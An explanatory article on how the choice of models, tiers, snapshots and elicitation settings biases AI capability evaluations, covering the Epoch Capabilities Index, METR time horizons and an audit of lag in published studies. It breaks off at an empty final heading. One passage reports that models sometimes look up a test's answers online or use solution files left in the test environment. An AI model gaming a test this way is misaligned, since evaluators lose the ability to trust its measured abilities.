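# Model selection bias in AI capability evaluations: how the choice of models distorts conclusions, and how to test several models or qualify the claim

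## How the choice of model shapes what an evaluation shows

Model selection bias arises in artificial intelligence (AI) research when the models that researchers test differ systematically from the models their conclusion is about. Suppose a team tests one cheap language model from last year, finds that it misreads contracts, and reports that "AI cannot read contracts". Even if the team marked every answer correctly, its conclusion may be wrong because it covers many models that the team did not test. "Model selection" here means choosing which AI systems to test, although statisticians use the term for choosing among equations to fit to a set of data.

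A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that researchers give a model to measure what it can do in some area. This definition follows *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The choice of model matters in these evaluations, as it does in propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help.

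### What an evaluator has to choose

Suppose an evaluator in autumn 2026 has written 200 questions about residential leases and wants to know how well AI answers them. Even if the evaluator considers only OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, there are many models to choose from. Each model is a single trained system, a large set of numerical weights that turns input text into output text. The models come in major generations, such as GPT-5 and GPT-6, with smaller updates in between, such as 6.1 and 6.2.

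A single model generation can include several tiers that differ in size, speed and price. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists four: Astra for the hardest work, Sol for nearly the same performance at a lower cost, Terra for speed and efficiency, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. A reader who sees only "GPT-6" in a headline cannot tell which tier was tested.

Price is a poor guide to capability when models were released at different times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cost less to run than the earlier Claude Fable 5 and did better at many tasks, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. An evaluator who chose Fable 5 on the assumption that the more expensive model was more capable would have tested the model that was weaker at those tasks.

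A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes as a way for developers to keep behaviour consistent. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* page, the company never changes the weights behind a model's full identifier, but for some earlier models it also accepts a shorter alias that points to the newest dated snapshot. Two evaluators who use the same alias months apart may therefore test different models. Even when the snapshot is fixed, Anthropic can change the surrounding software, such as the safety classifiers, which sometimes causes small differences in behaviour.

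The frontier model is the most capable model publicly available on a given date, though developers may have stronger unreleased ones. New releases quickly replace the frontier model. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI's strongest public model was GPT-6 Astra. In November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls "our new frontier model". A company can rank its own models this way, but researchers need a common scale to determine which company leads.

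After picking a snapshot, the evaluator has to decide how to run it. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to draw out a model's ability: the prompt's wording, the available tools, the surrounding software, the number of attempts, and the reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers). GPT-6.1 Sol has five effort levels, from low to max. The result "GPT-6.1 Sol scored 70%" is therefore incomplete without details such as "at medium effort, in one attempt, without web search".

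Poor elicitation can make a score too low or too high. The International Network warns that default settings may hide an ability that the model has. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt on the questions that produce the final score will get a score that is too high, because the prompt suits those questions and little else. The guide's remedy is to tune on one set of questions and report results on another.

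### The models tested and the models meant

The target population is the set of models that a claim is meant to cover, such as every model on sale in 2026, the models that tenants consult about their leases, or only the strongest model. Authors often leave it unstated, so readers supply their own. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes the resulting gap in published research as the difference between the systems whose performance a paper reports and the systems that a reasonable reader today would take the paper to be about. This gap grows after publication, as readers come to have newer models in mind.

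A hypothetical case shows how a finding can lose the details of which model was tested and how. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small model from an old generation, on medical cases, with no worked examples in the prompt, no reasoning mode and no web search. They conclude in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads the headline reasonably assumes it applies to current AI.

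For a claim about the typical model, the bias is the average score of the models tested minus the average score of all models in the target population. For a claim about the best that AI can do, it is the highest score among the models tested minus the highest score in the target population. A negative bias means that the evaluation understates AI capability.

Selection bias differs from bad luck in that testing more models chosen the same way does not remove it. An evaluator who tests only free models will keep understating frontier capabilities, however many free models the test includes. If an evaluator instead draws three models at random and happens to get three weak ones, a larger random sample would probably correct the error. A test of one model has no selection bias if the conclusion is only about that model.

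Testing old and cheap models understates what AI can do, and the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor finds that published studies commonly test models well behind the frontier. Hand-picking variants has the opposite effect. A developer might try many versions of a model on a test and publish only the best score, which is partly luck, while customers receive a different version. A milder overstatement occurs without hand-picking when an evaluator tests the most expensive model at its highest setting and readers assume that the free chatbot on their phone performs as well.

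### An invented example

Every number here is made up. The lease test has 200 questions, and trainee letting agents average 70% on it. Four models are on the market. Among tenants who ask AI about a lease, 10% use model A, 60% use B, 25% use C and 5% use D. Weighting the models' test scores by those shares gives 65%, which is the score tenants get on average.

| Invented model | Score | Error as an estimate of what tenants get | Error as an estimate of the frontier |
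|---|---|---|---|
| A: last generation, cheapest tier | 40% | −25 points | −55 points |
| B: current generation, cheapest tier | 60% | −5 points | −35 points |
| C: current generation, middle tier | 80% | +15 points | −15 points |
| D: current generation, top tier | 95% | +30 points | 0 |

An evaluator who tests A or B can write that "AI reads leases worse than a trainee", while one who tests C or D can write that it reads them better. Both use the same questions, marking and trainees, and neither has made a measurement error.

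Model B's score of 60% is a fair estimate of what tenants get but a very bad estimate of frontier performance. Whether B is a biased choice therefore depends on what the conclusion is about.

### What each kind of claim needs

One success is enough to support the claim "an AI system can do X". If model D reads leases well, then at least one AI system can read leases, even if A and B cannot. But the success has to come from the ability being tested. The International Network notes that models sometimes search for a test's answers online or find solution files left in the test environment, and that the questions may have been in a model's training data. The claim is also limited to what the elicitation showed, so one correct answer in fifty attempts supports only "can sometimes do X".

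The claim "AI cannot do X" covers every model and every reasonable way of running it, so one model's failure in one setup cannot establish it. A refusal is even weaker evidence, because a model with safeguards may decline a task it can do. Evaluators can support a narrower, dated claim, such as "None of the five strongest public models in November 2026 did X at maximum reasoning effort with web search." A better prompt might still get one of those models to do X.

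In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman (2021) objected that researchers kept presenting the failures of weak or dated systems as limits of the whole technology. In one of his examples, BERT, a language model from 2018, did slightly worse than chance on a test of commonsense reasoning. DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could run in nearly the same way, got 96%. A paper that tested only BERT would have supported a conclusion about language models in general that was already false.

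Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the current best, and whether somebody designed the test to trick that model or one like it. He deliberately proposed no such rule for successes, reasoning that developers tend to repeat a success on each new generation of models, while few people go back to retest a failure. A mistaken claim that AI cannot do a task can therefore persist for years after a newer model has done it.

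Some people who say "cannot" are making a theoretical argument, which needs no sample of models. Bowman discusses the claim by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn meaning. He accepts it under some definitions of "meaning", but points out that the argument alone can't be used to predict how well such a system will do a task that takes place entirely in text, such as translation. Writers who cite the argument as if it were a test result confuse a theoretical claim with an empirical one.

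A claim that "AI typically does X" requires a sample of models and a rule for weighting them. Counting each model once may give a different answer from weighting each by how much it is used. The sample also needs variety. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so five of them provide less evidence than five from separate companies. How many models are enough is a statistical question that arises in the 19-model persuasion experiments.

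To support the claim that "AI is getting better at X", an evaluator needs to test several generations of models under one protocol. In the lease example, the fair comparison is between A and B, the cheapest tiers of successive generations, and it shows a gain of 20 points. Comparing A with D shows a gain of 55 points, but most of that comes from D being in a more expensive tier. Similarly, an evaluator who tested a top-tier model one year and a cheap one the next could wrongly report that AI had got worse. Even within the same tier, it takes more than two generations to tell whether a change is a trend.

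The International Network says that evaluators should always mark answers by the same criteria. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt depends on their purpose. An identical prompt keeps conditions equal but may suit one model badly. Tailoring the prompt to each model gives a closer measure of what each can do, but the results then also depend on the evaluator's skill. Either approach is defensible for measuring a trend, provided the evaluator uses the same one throughout.

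### Which models the question calls for

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities should test frontier models, because one available model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack is a risk even if twenty weaker ones can't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) follows this principle, and the charts in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* plot the best model so far in each area. Forecasters also need results from frontier models, because abilities that first appear in an expensive model can soon appear in a cheaper one, as happened with Claude Opus 5.

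The effects of AI on the public depend on which models the public uses. In August 2026, OpenAI made its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the default on ChatGPT's free and entry-level plans, according to its *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. In October, OpenAI moved those users to GPT-6 Luna, gave subscribers on higher plans GPT-6 Sol, and kept GPT-6 Astra for the "Pro" reasoning option, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Researchers studying how ChatGPT affects schoolchildren's homework would probably learn more from testing Luna than Astra, and would need to record the month because the default model changes.

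Purchasers need to answer the narrowest question. A housing charity that wants a lease assistant needs to know how one model snapshot performs with the charity's own prompts and documents. It should test through the provider it intends to pay, since the International Network cautions that different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A league table of fifty models is useful to the charity mainly for drawing up a shortlist.

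### Why evaluators still test one model

Cost is the obvious reason. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill text) and Claude Haiku 5.5 from $0.50, so Fable cost up to 80 times as much. Suppose the lease evaluator runs each of the 200 questions five times, at 10,000 output tokens an answer. The output would cost $400 on Fable and as little as $5 on Haiku. For a short written test, $400 is affordable. The expense becomes serious when each task runs for hours or experts must mark every answer by hand. In a trial with human participants, each extra model may need its own group of people.

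Limited access also restricts which models evaluators can test. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, only verified organisations can use a sister model for cybersecurity work. Outsiders can test unreleased models only if the developer gives them access.

New models also come out faster than any team can collect data, write a paper and get it through peer review. OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol into its work and coding products on 22 September 2026, began replacing it with GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and announced GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Switching models mid-study would break the study's own comparison, so a protocol that names one model at the start usually ends with that model. Bowman adds that researchers who analyse how models fail often stay with an older one to be sure they can reproduce effects others have reported.

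It is unknown how much each of these reasons matters in practice. Gringras and Salahshoor mention publication delays and lack of access as possible explanations, but say they do not know why researchers chose the models they did. Habit may also play a part. In 2026 the US standards agency NIST wrote in its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

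## The Epoch Capabilities Index: comparing models tested on different benchmarks

Suppose the hypothetical study of GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and reports that the model solved 40% of the study's medical cases. A reader in late 2026 wants to know how large the gap is between that model and current ones. The reader could compare their scores on a shared benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, but often there isn't one because researchers rarely give the same test to models released years apart.

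Even when two models have taken the same test, their scores may not show which is more capable if the test is much too hard or too easy for both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the leading models all score near the top, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to the research group Epoch AI.

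The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to get around both problems. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, so that even models with no test in common can be compared. The paper by Ho and colleagues describes the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper and employs two of its five authors, and its models appear in the index. Epoch AI, however, owns and runs the index.

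### From a test score to a capability

The method starts from an assumption about how capability turns into a score. A model far too weak for a benchmark gets close to 0%, a model far too strong gets close to 100%, and between those extremes the score climbs along an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI writes the curve as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in ECI points. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope, α, which sets how fast the score changes as capability moves away from difficulty.

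WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark better separates models close to its own difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

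### How shared models link the tests

Epoch AI estimates models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties together from the scores, since neither is known in advance. This works because some models have been tested on more than one benchmark.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. An old test and a new test both have a slope of 0.1. Model P, an early model, took only the old test and scored 50%. Model R, a recent one, took only the new test and scored 73%. Model Q took both, scoring 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between a model and a test:

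C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

P's 50% on the old test puts it level with that test's difficulty. If we set that level at 120, Q's 88% on the same test puts Q 20 points higher, at 140. Q's 27% on the new test puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty, so the new test is at 150. R's 73% on the new test puts it 10 points above that, at 160. R is therefore 40 points ahead of P, although they never answered the same question. The formula also estimates the missing scores.

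| Invented model | Capability | Old test (difficulty 120) | New test (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 120 | 50%, measured | 5%, predicted |
| Q | 140 | 88%, measured | 27%, measured |
| R | 160 | 98%, predicted | 73%, measured |

Q is the only link between P and R in this example, so an error in Q's score would distort the estimated gap between them. Suppose some of the new test's questions were in Q's training data, and Q scored 50% when it would otherwise have scored 27%. The new test would then look 10 points easier, and R would drop from 160 to 150 even though its answers were the same.

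More overlap reduces this risk. Ho and colleagues fitted their version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They excluded models with fewer than four benchmark results. The current index also requires at least four of a model's scores to fall between 10% and 90%, since scores at the extremes carry little information about how capable a model is.

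The fit does not use release dates or figures for computing power, so the rise in scores over time is a finding and is not built into the method.

The index also needs a fixed zero point and unit, because the predicted scores don't determine them. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the gaps between them, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. So would doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes, although the gaps would then double. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Every other model's capability is relative to those two.

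In November 2026 Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian version of the method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model as well as a central estimate. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. The Bayesian version also lets Epoch AI estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. For GPT-6 Astra, that probability is 72% against Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% against Claude Fable 5.1, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An evaluator who treats Astra as more capable than Opus 5.5 therefore has about a 28% chance of being wrong.

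### Where models stood in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record score of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026, for Epoch AI) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 later that month. The older scores below come from Epoch AI's list before it changed its method. The change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

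| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 156 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

GPT-4o mini, the model in the medical study, is about 47 points behind Fable 5.2. Based on the fitted curves, GPT-4o mini's predicted scores are 19% on WeirdML and 2% on ARC-AGI, compared with 91% and over 99% for Fable 5.2. These predictions don't apply to medical cases, because nobody has estimated a difficulty or slope for those.

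The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. GPT-5 nano scored 9 points lower than GPT-5, which OpenAI released on the same day. At the frontier's rate of progress, choosing the cheap tier lowered the score about as much as choosing a frontier model eight months older would have. A year later, the cheap-tier model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 156, 6 points above the old flagship, GPT-5.

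The choice of models also affects estimates of how fast capabilities improve. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so an estimate based on them alone would have been less than half the frontier's rate. The estimate also depends on where the analyst splits the trend. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI split it at April 2024 and found an improvement of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after.

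The figure of 14 points a year may already be too low. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the frontier gained 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year, though ending the count on a record-breaking model inflates the rate. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is above the earlier trend but is only one data point. Stronger evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's internal data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

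### METR's time horizon

METR also publishes a measure of pace in units that are easier to understand. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page describes the method. METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each task in its collection, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

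A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes, because the horizon doesn't measure how long the model works. The model also can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, since the horizon depends on which tasks METR collected, and most of them involve software.

METR uses the time people take to do a task in the way the ECI uses difficulty. Because METR measures this time directly, it doesn't need shared models to link one test to another. But it does need people to do the tasks, or someone to estimate how long they would take, and this gets harder as the tasks get longer. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its collection had relatively few tasks left that the newest models failed. The next update added tasks that take people far longer.

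That update came out on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon for a public model was about an hour in March 2025, and on the new, harder tasks it now reaches 27 hours. In January, METR had estimated slower growth, with horizons doubling every 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and every 196 days since 2019.

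METR concentrates on leading public models and skips some releases because it lacks capacity. The doubling time therefore describes progress at the frontier, not how fast the models on free plans improve. A researcher who tested a free-plan model can't use the doubling time to estimate how far behind the study has fallen.

The two measures agree fairly well for the models that have both. Ho and colleagues found that the capability estimate accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gain takes a little over four months, which is close to the doubling time METR finds. This agreement is good evidence that the index isn't an artefact of Epoch AI's choice of formula, but weaker evidence about AI in general, because both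 measures rely heavily on programming, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

METR has some direct evidence on such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

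### What eighteen months amount to

If the length of the tasks that frontier models can manage doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. If a study tested a frontier model that could manage tasks that take a person half an hour, and was published 18 months later, the frontier would by then be at tasks that take a person 16 hours.

The factor depends heavily on the doubling time. Over the same 18 months, METR's 131-day estimate gives a factor of about 18, and the 196-day estimate gives a factor of about 7. All three factors are large, but anyone who quotes "32 times" should also quote the doubling time it assumes.

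The factor of 32 also doesn't apply to the study's own results, since a model that solved 40% of the medical cases can improve to 100% at most. How much the score rises depends on the test. Eighteen months at 14 ECI points a year is 21 points, enough to lift a model from 50% to about 84% on a test with WeirdML's slope and to about 99% on one with ARC-AGI's. The score on another task might hardly change because the old model had already reached the ceiling, the task calls for judgement that has improved more slowly, or the questions leave out facts that any doctor would need. The doubling time is a good reason to doubt that an old failure still holds, but finding out whether it does requires running the test again with newer models.

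### What the index leaves out

The formula gives each model a single capability value, but real models are better at some tasks than others. Ho and colleagues compared predicted scores with actual ones and found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and one of them did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues also cite a separate analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which found that a second factor explains much of the variation in scores that general capability doesn't. Burnham named this factor "Claudiness", meaning strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and mathematics.

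The model with the higher index isn't always the better one for an evaluator to test. Claude Opus 5 did better than Claude Fable 5 at many tasks but scored about a point lower on the index, with ranges that overlapped almost completely. The problem is greatest for highly specialised models, which Epoch AI warns may score low despite being very capable in their own field. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and an evaluator studying one of those fields should start with its index.

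The scores behind the index also have faults. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models trail closed ones. Developers may also publish only their flattering results. Epoch AI counters this by running tests itself and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. But those leaderboards often use different prompts and software for different models, so part of a gap between two models may come from differences in elicitation.

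Small technical choices can matter as well. The Bayesian method can't handle a perfect score, so Epoch AI replaces 100% with 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this cut-off. This is probably because the formula turns small differences between scores near 100% into large differences in estimated capability. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a model 69 points above the test's difficulty, and 99.99% to one 92 points above it.

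An ECI score, such as Fable 5.2's 174, is informative only when compared with another model's score. Ratios between scores aren't meaningful, so a model that scores 174 isn't 16% more capable than one that scores 150. Old scores can also change, because each new result changes the joint fit. A paper that cites an ECI score should give the date its author looked it up.

Sources disagree on whether equal differences in score mean equal improvements. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a step from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no measure of AI has this property, and that a small step in a benchmark score may be a huge step in real capability, or the reverse. The objection is serious for claims that progress has doubled in speed,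 since these compare the sizes of steps at different heights on the scale. It matters much less for showing that one model is well behind another, which is the most important use here. A different S-shaped curve might change the distance between GPT-4o mini and Fable 5.2, but it is very unlikely to reverse their order.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do any particular job. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An evaluator can still use the index to choose models and to describe how far they were from the frontier, as Gringras and Salahshoor do for published studies.

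### Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis index

Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by votes. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A rating system like the Elo system in chess turns the votes into scores. This resembles Epoch AI's method, since two models that have never been matched directly can be compared through opponents they share. But the votes record visitors' preferences, which may depend as much on style as on correctness, and developers have improved their rankings by choosing which variants to enter. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of the ECI because its formula needs scores that run from 0 to 1.

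Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gives every model the same set of tests. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, it runs every component benchmark itself for its profession-specific indexes. Using a common set of tests removes the need for shared models to link different benchmarks and makes differences in set-up less of a concern. However, this approach covers a shorter period, because most models from 2023 will score near zero on a set hard enough for current models.

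Claude Fable 5.2 leads the company's main Intelligence Index, which covers nine sets of tests, with a score of 65. This score is unrelated to its 174 on the ECI. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach its Intelligence Index score. A clinic that gives its chatbot ten seconds to answer a patient would be using the same model under very different elicitation, and neither index measures how well it would do there.

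## The Frontier Lag audit: how old and how weak the models in published studies are

Gringras and Salahshoor's Frontier Lag audit, first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, used the ECI to measure how far the models in published studies were behind the best models of the day. The median study's gap was 10.45 points, or about nine months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

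The headline figure depends on when each team ran its tests, which most papers don't say. Among the papers that do, the median gap is only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. Published studies clearly tend to test models behind the frontier, but the size of the gap is much less certain than the headline figure suggests.

The audit separates three reasons a result may understate what current AI can do. Temporal lag comes from testing an old model. Tier lag comes from testing a weaker model when the same developer already offered a stronger one of about the same age. Unreported configuration means that a paper leaves out settings, such as whether the model could use tools. The ECI gap combines the first two. Missing settings have no ECI value, so Gringras and Salahshoor counted how often papers reported them.

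### How the audit works

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of academic publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Claude". They found 112,303 records and kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Medicine was the largest field, and the others included law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

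Frontier Lag used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to extract the information because paying people to read so many papers would have been too expensive. From each title and abstract, DeepSeek recorded which models the researchers had tested, whether the conclusion was favourable, and whether the conclusion was about those models or about language models in general. For the 4,766 papers with a machine-readable PDF, it also searched the full text for the test date and the settings.

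To calculate a paper's gap, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the ECI of the highest-scoring model the paper tested from the ECI of the best model publicly available on the test date. This method favors papers that tested several models, since a study of GPT-4o mini and a frontier model counts as a frontier study. They could calculate a gap for 12,668 papers.

The extraction had problems. When the two researchers coded a sample themselves, they agreed on a paper's main model only 72% of the time. Their registered plan required them to stop at that level of agreement, but they continued and later switched to a fixed rule of taking each paper's highest-scoring model. That rule doesn't inflate the result, since using the listed model that was furthest behind would have given a median gap of 14.01 points.

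The search also missed papers that don't name a language model in their title or abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate from a random sample of other records that they found about 60% of the relevant papers in two large topic areas. The missed papers tested models slightly further behind the frontier, if anything.

### The gap and its growth

About 82% of the papers tested only models below the frontier, and 17% tested the frontier model itself. The middle half of the gaps to the frontier ranged from 1.12 to 16.72 points. Gringras and Salahshoor found that successive generations in the same model line differ by about 12 points on average, so the median paper was almost one generation behind. The median gap was smallest in scientific reasoning, at 3.09 points, and largest in education, at 12.63.

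The Frontier Lag audit also reports an extremely small p-value for the gap being above zero, but acknowledges that this result is nearly tautological, because a tested model can hardly be ahead of the best one available. The size of the gap is the informative result.

The gap grew by 4.07 points per year of publication (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). At the frontier's recent pace, that adds about three and a half months of lag each year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period of the audit, which implies that the models in papers improved about two-thirds as fast.

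The gap grew unevenly. Its median was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, fell to 2.21 in 2024, and rose to 14.01 for 2025 and early 2026. This pattern probably reflects which models researchers used most. In 2023 the most common was GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-4 was already available. GPT-4 became the most common in early 2024, when few models were much better. It stayed so until GPT-4o replaced it in the autumn of 2025, a year after reasoning models had begun to raise the frontier. A forecast that adds four points a year would miss swings like these.

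Some papers were much further behind. In 983 papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, and the median gap to the frontier was 29 points, or about two years of progress. But many of these papers identify the model only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Testing the headline figure

Only 877 of 4,757 full texts (18.4%) state when the researchers ran their tests. The share was 28% for medical papers and 5% for coding papers. For papers without a date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. They then tried other delays. The last column below converts each median gap into months at 14 points a year.

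| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 13 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 11 |
| 180 days (the headline) | 10.45 | 9 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 7 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 3 |
| Stated dates only (746 papers) | 3.52 | 3 |

If we assume a longer delay between testing and publication, the test date moves earlier, when the frontier was lower, so the gap shrinks. The 180-day default is probably too short for journal articles. Gringras and Salahshoor chose it because it is close to the median time between submission and publication, but researchers also need time before submission to analyse their results and write them up.

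The 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model are not a random sample, so the 3.52-point figure can't simply be treated as a corrected version of 10.45. Medical papers are over-represented, and researchers who report a date may also choose models more carefully. Still, the 3.52-point figure doesn't rely on guessed dates, and it is close to the result for a one-year delay. If most teams finish testing many months before they submit, the typical gap at the time of testing is well below 10 points.

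The top row of the table assumes no delay, so it gives roughly the gap on the day of publication, which matters more to someone who has just read the paper. That gap is about 15 points, or a year of progress, and it has grown. Gringras and Salahshoor compared average scores with the frontier in the month of publication and found a difference of about 22 points by April 2026.

How the audit treats the name "ChatGPT" matters almost as much as the dates. In 1,897 of the scored papers, researchers gave only that name for the main model, and the audit assumes they used GPT-3.5 Turbo. This assumption can be checked in 189 of these papers, where the full text identifies an OpenAI model more exactly. It made the gap too large in 119 papers, was right in 70, and never made the gap too small. Assigning a likely model by date lowers the overall median from 10.45 to 9.01, and leaving out every paper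 that uses only the name "ChatGPT" lowers it to 7.49. Under the most generous assumption, that everyone used the best model ChatGPT offered on any plan, the median is 2.21.

The median gap stays above zero under all these assumptions, and also when Gringras and Salahshoor replace the ECI with Arena ratings or the Artificial Analysis index. The yearly growth also stays positive, but ranges from 1.83 points with a one-year delay to 6.03 with no delay. Anyone who cites the 10.45 figure should add that it rests mostly on estimated dates.

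### The tier result and a one-day difference

To measure tier lag, Gringras and Salahshoor looked for papers whose main model had a higher-scoring sibling. A sibling was a model from the same family, released within 90 days of the main model and already available at the time of the test. In the 4,014 papers they found, the main model scored a median of 12.63 points below its best sibling. The difference had to be positive, since a paper qualified only if a better sibling existed.

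Of these papers, 2,588 compare the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. In the audit's data, the two models were released 90 days apart, so the pair just qualifies. But OpenAI gives GPT-4's release date as 14 March 2023, which makes the interval 91 days and disqualifies the pair. When Gringras and Salahshoor corrected the date, the median fell to 8.54 points. Nearly all the papers stayed in the analysis, because most of those affected had another, closer sibling.

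GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also a poor example of tier lag because they are successive generations by name. A researcher who tested GPT-3.5 in late 2023 was using an older model as well as a cheaper one. On the Artificial Analysis index, the median tier gap is zero, for reasons Gringras and Salahshoor could not identify. The audit therefore gives no reliable figure for how much researchers lose by choosing cheap tiers. The 9-point difference between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 is a better example, but it is only one pair.

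### What papers leave out

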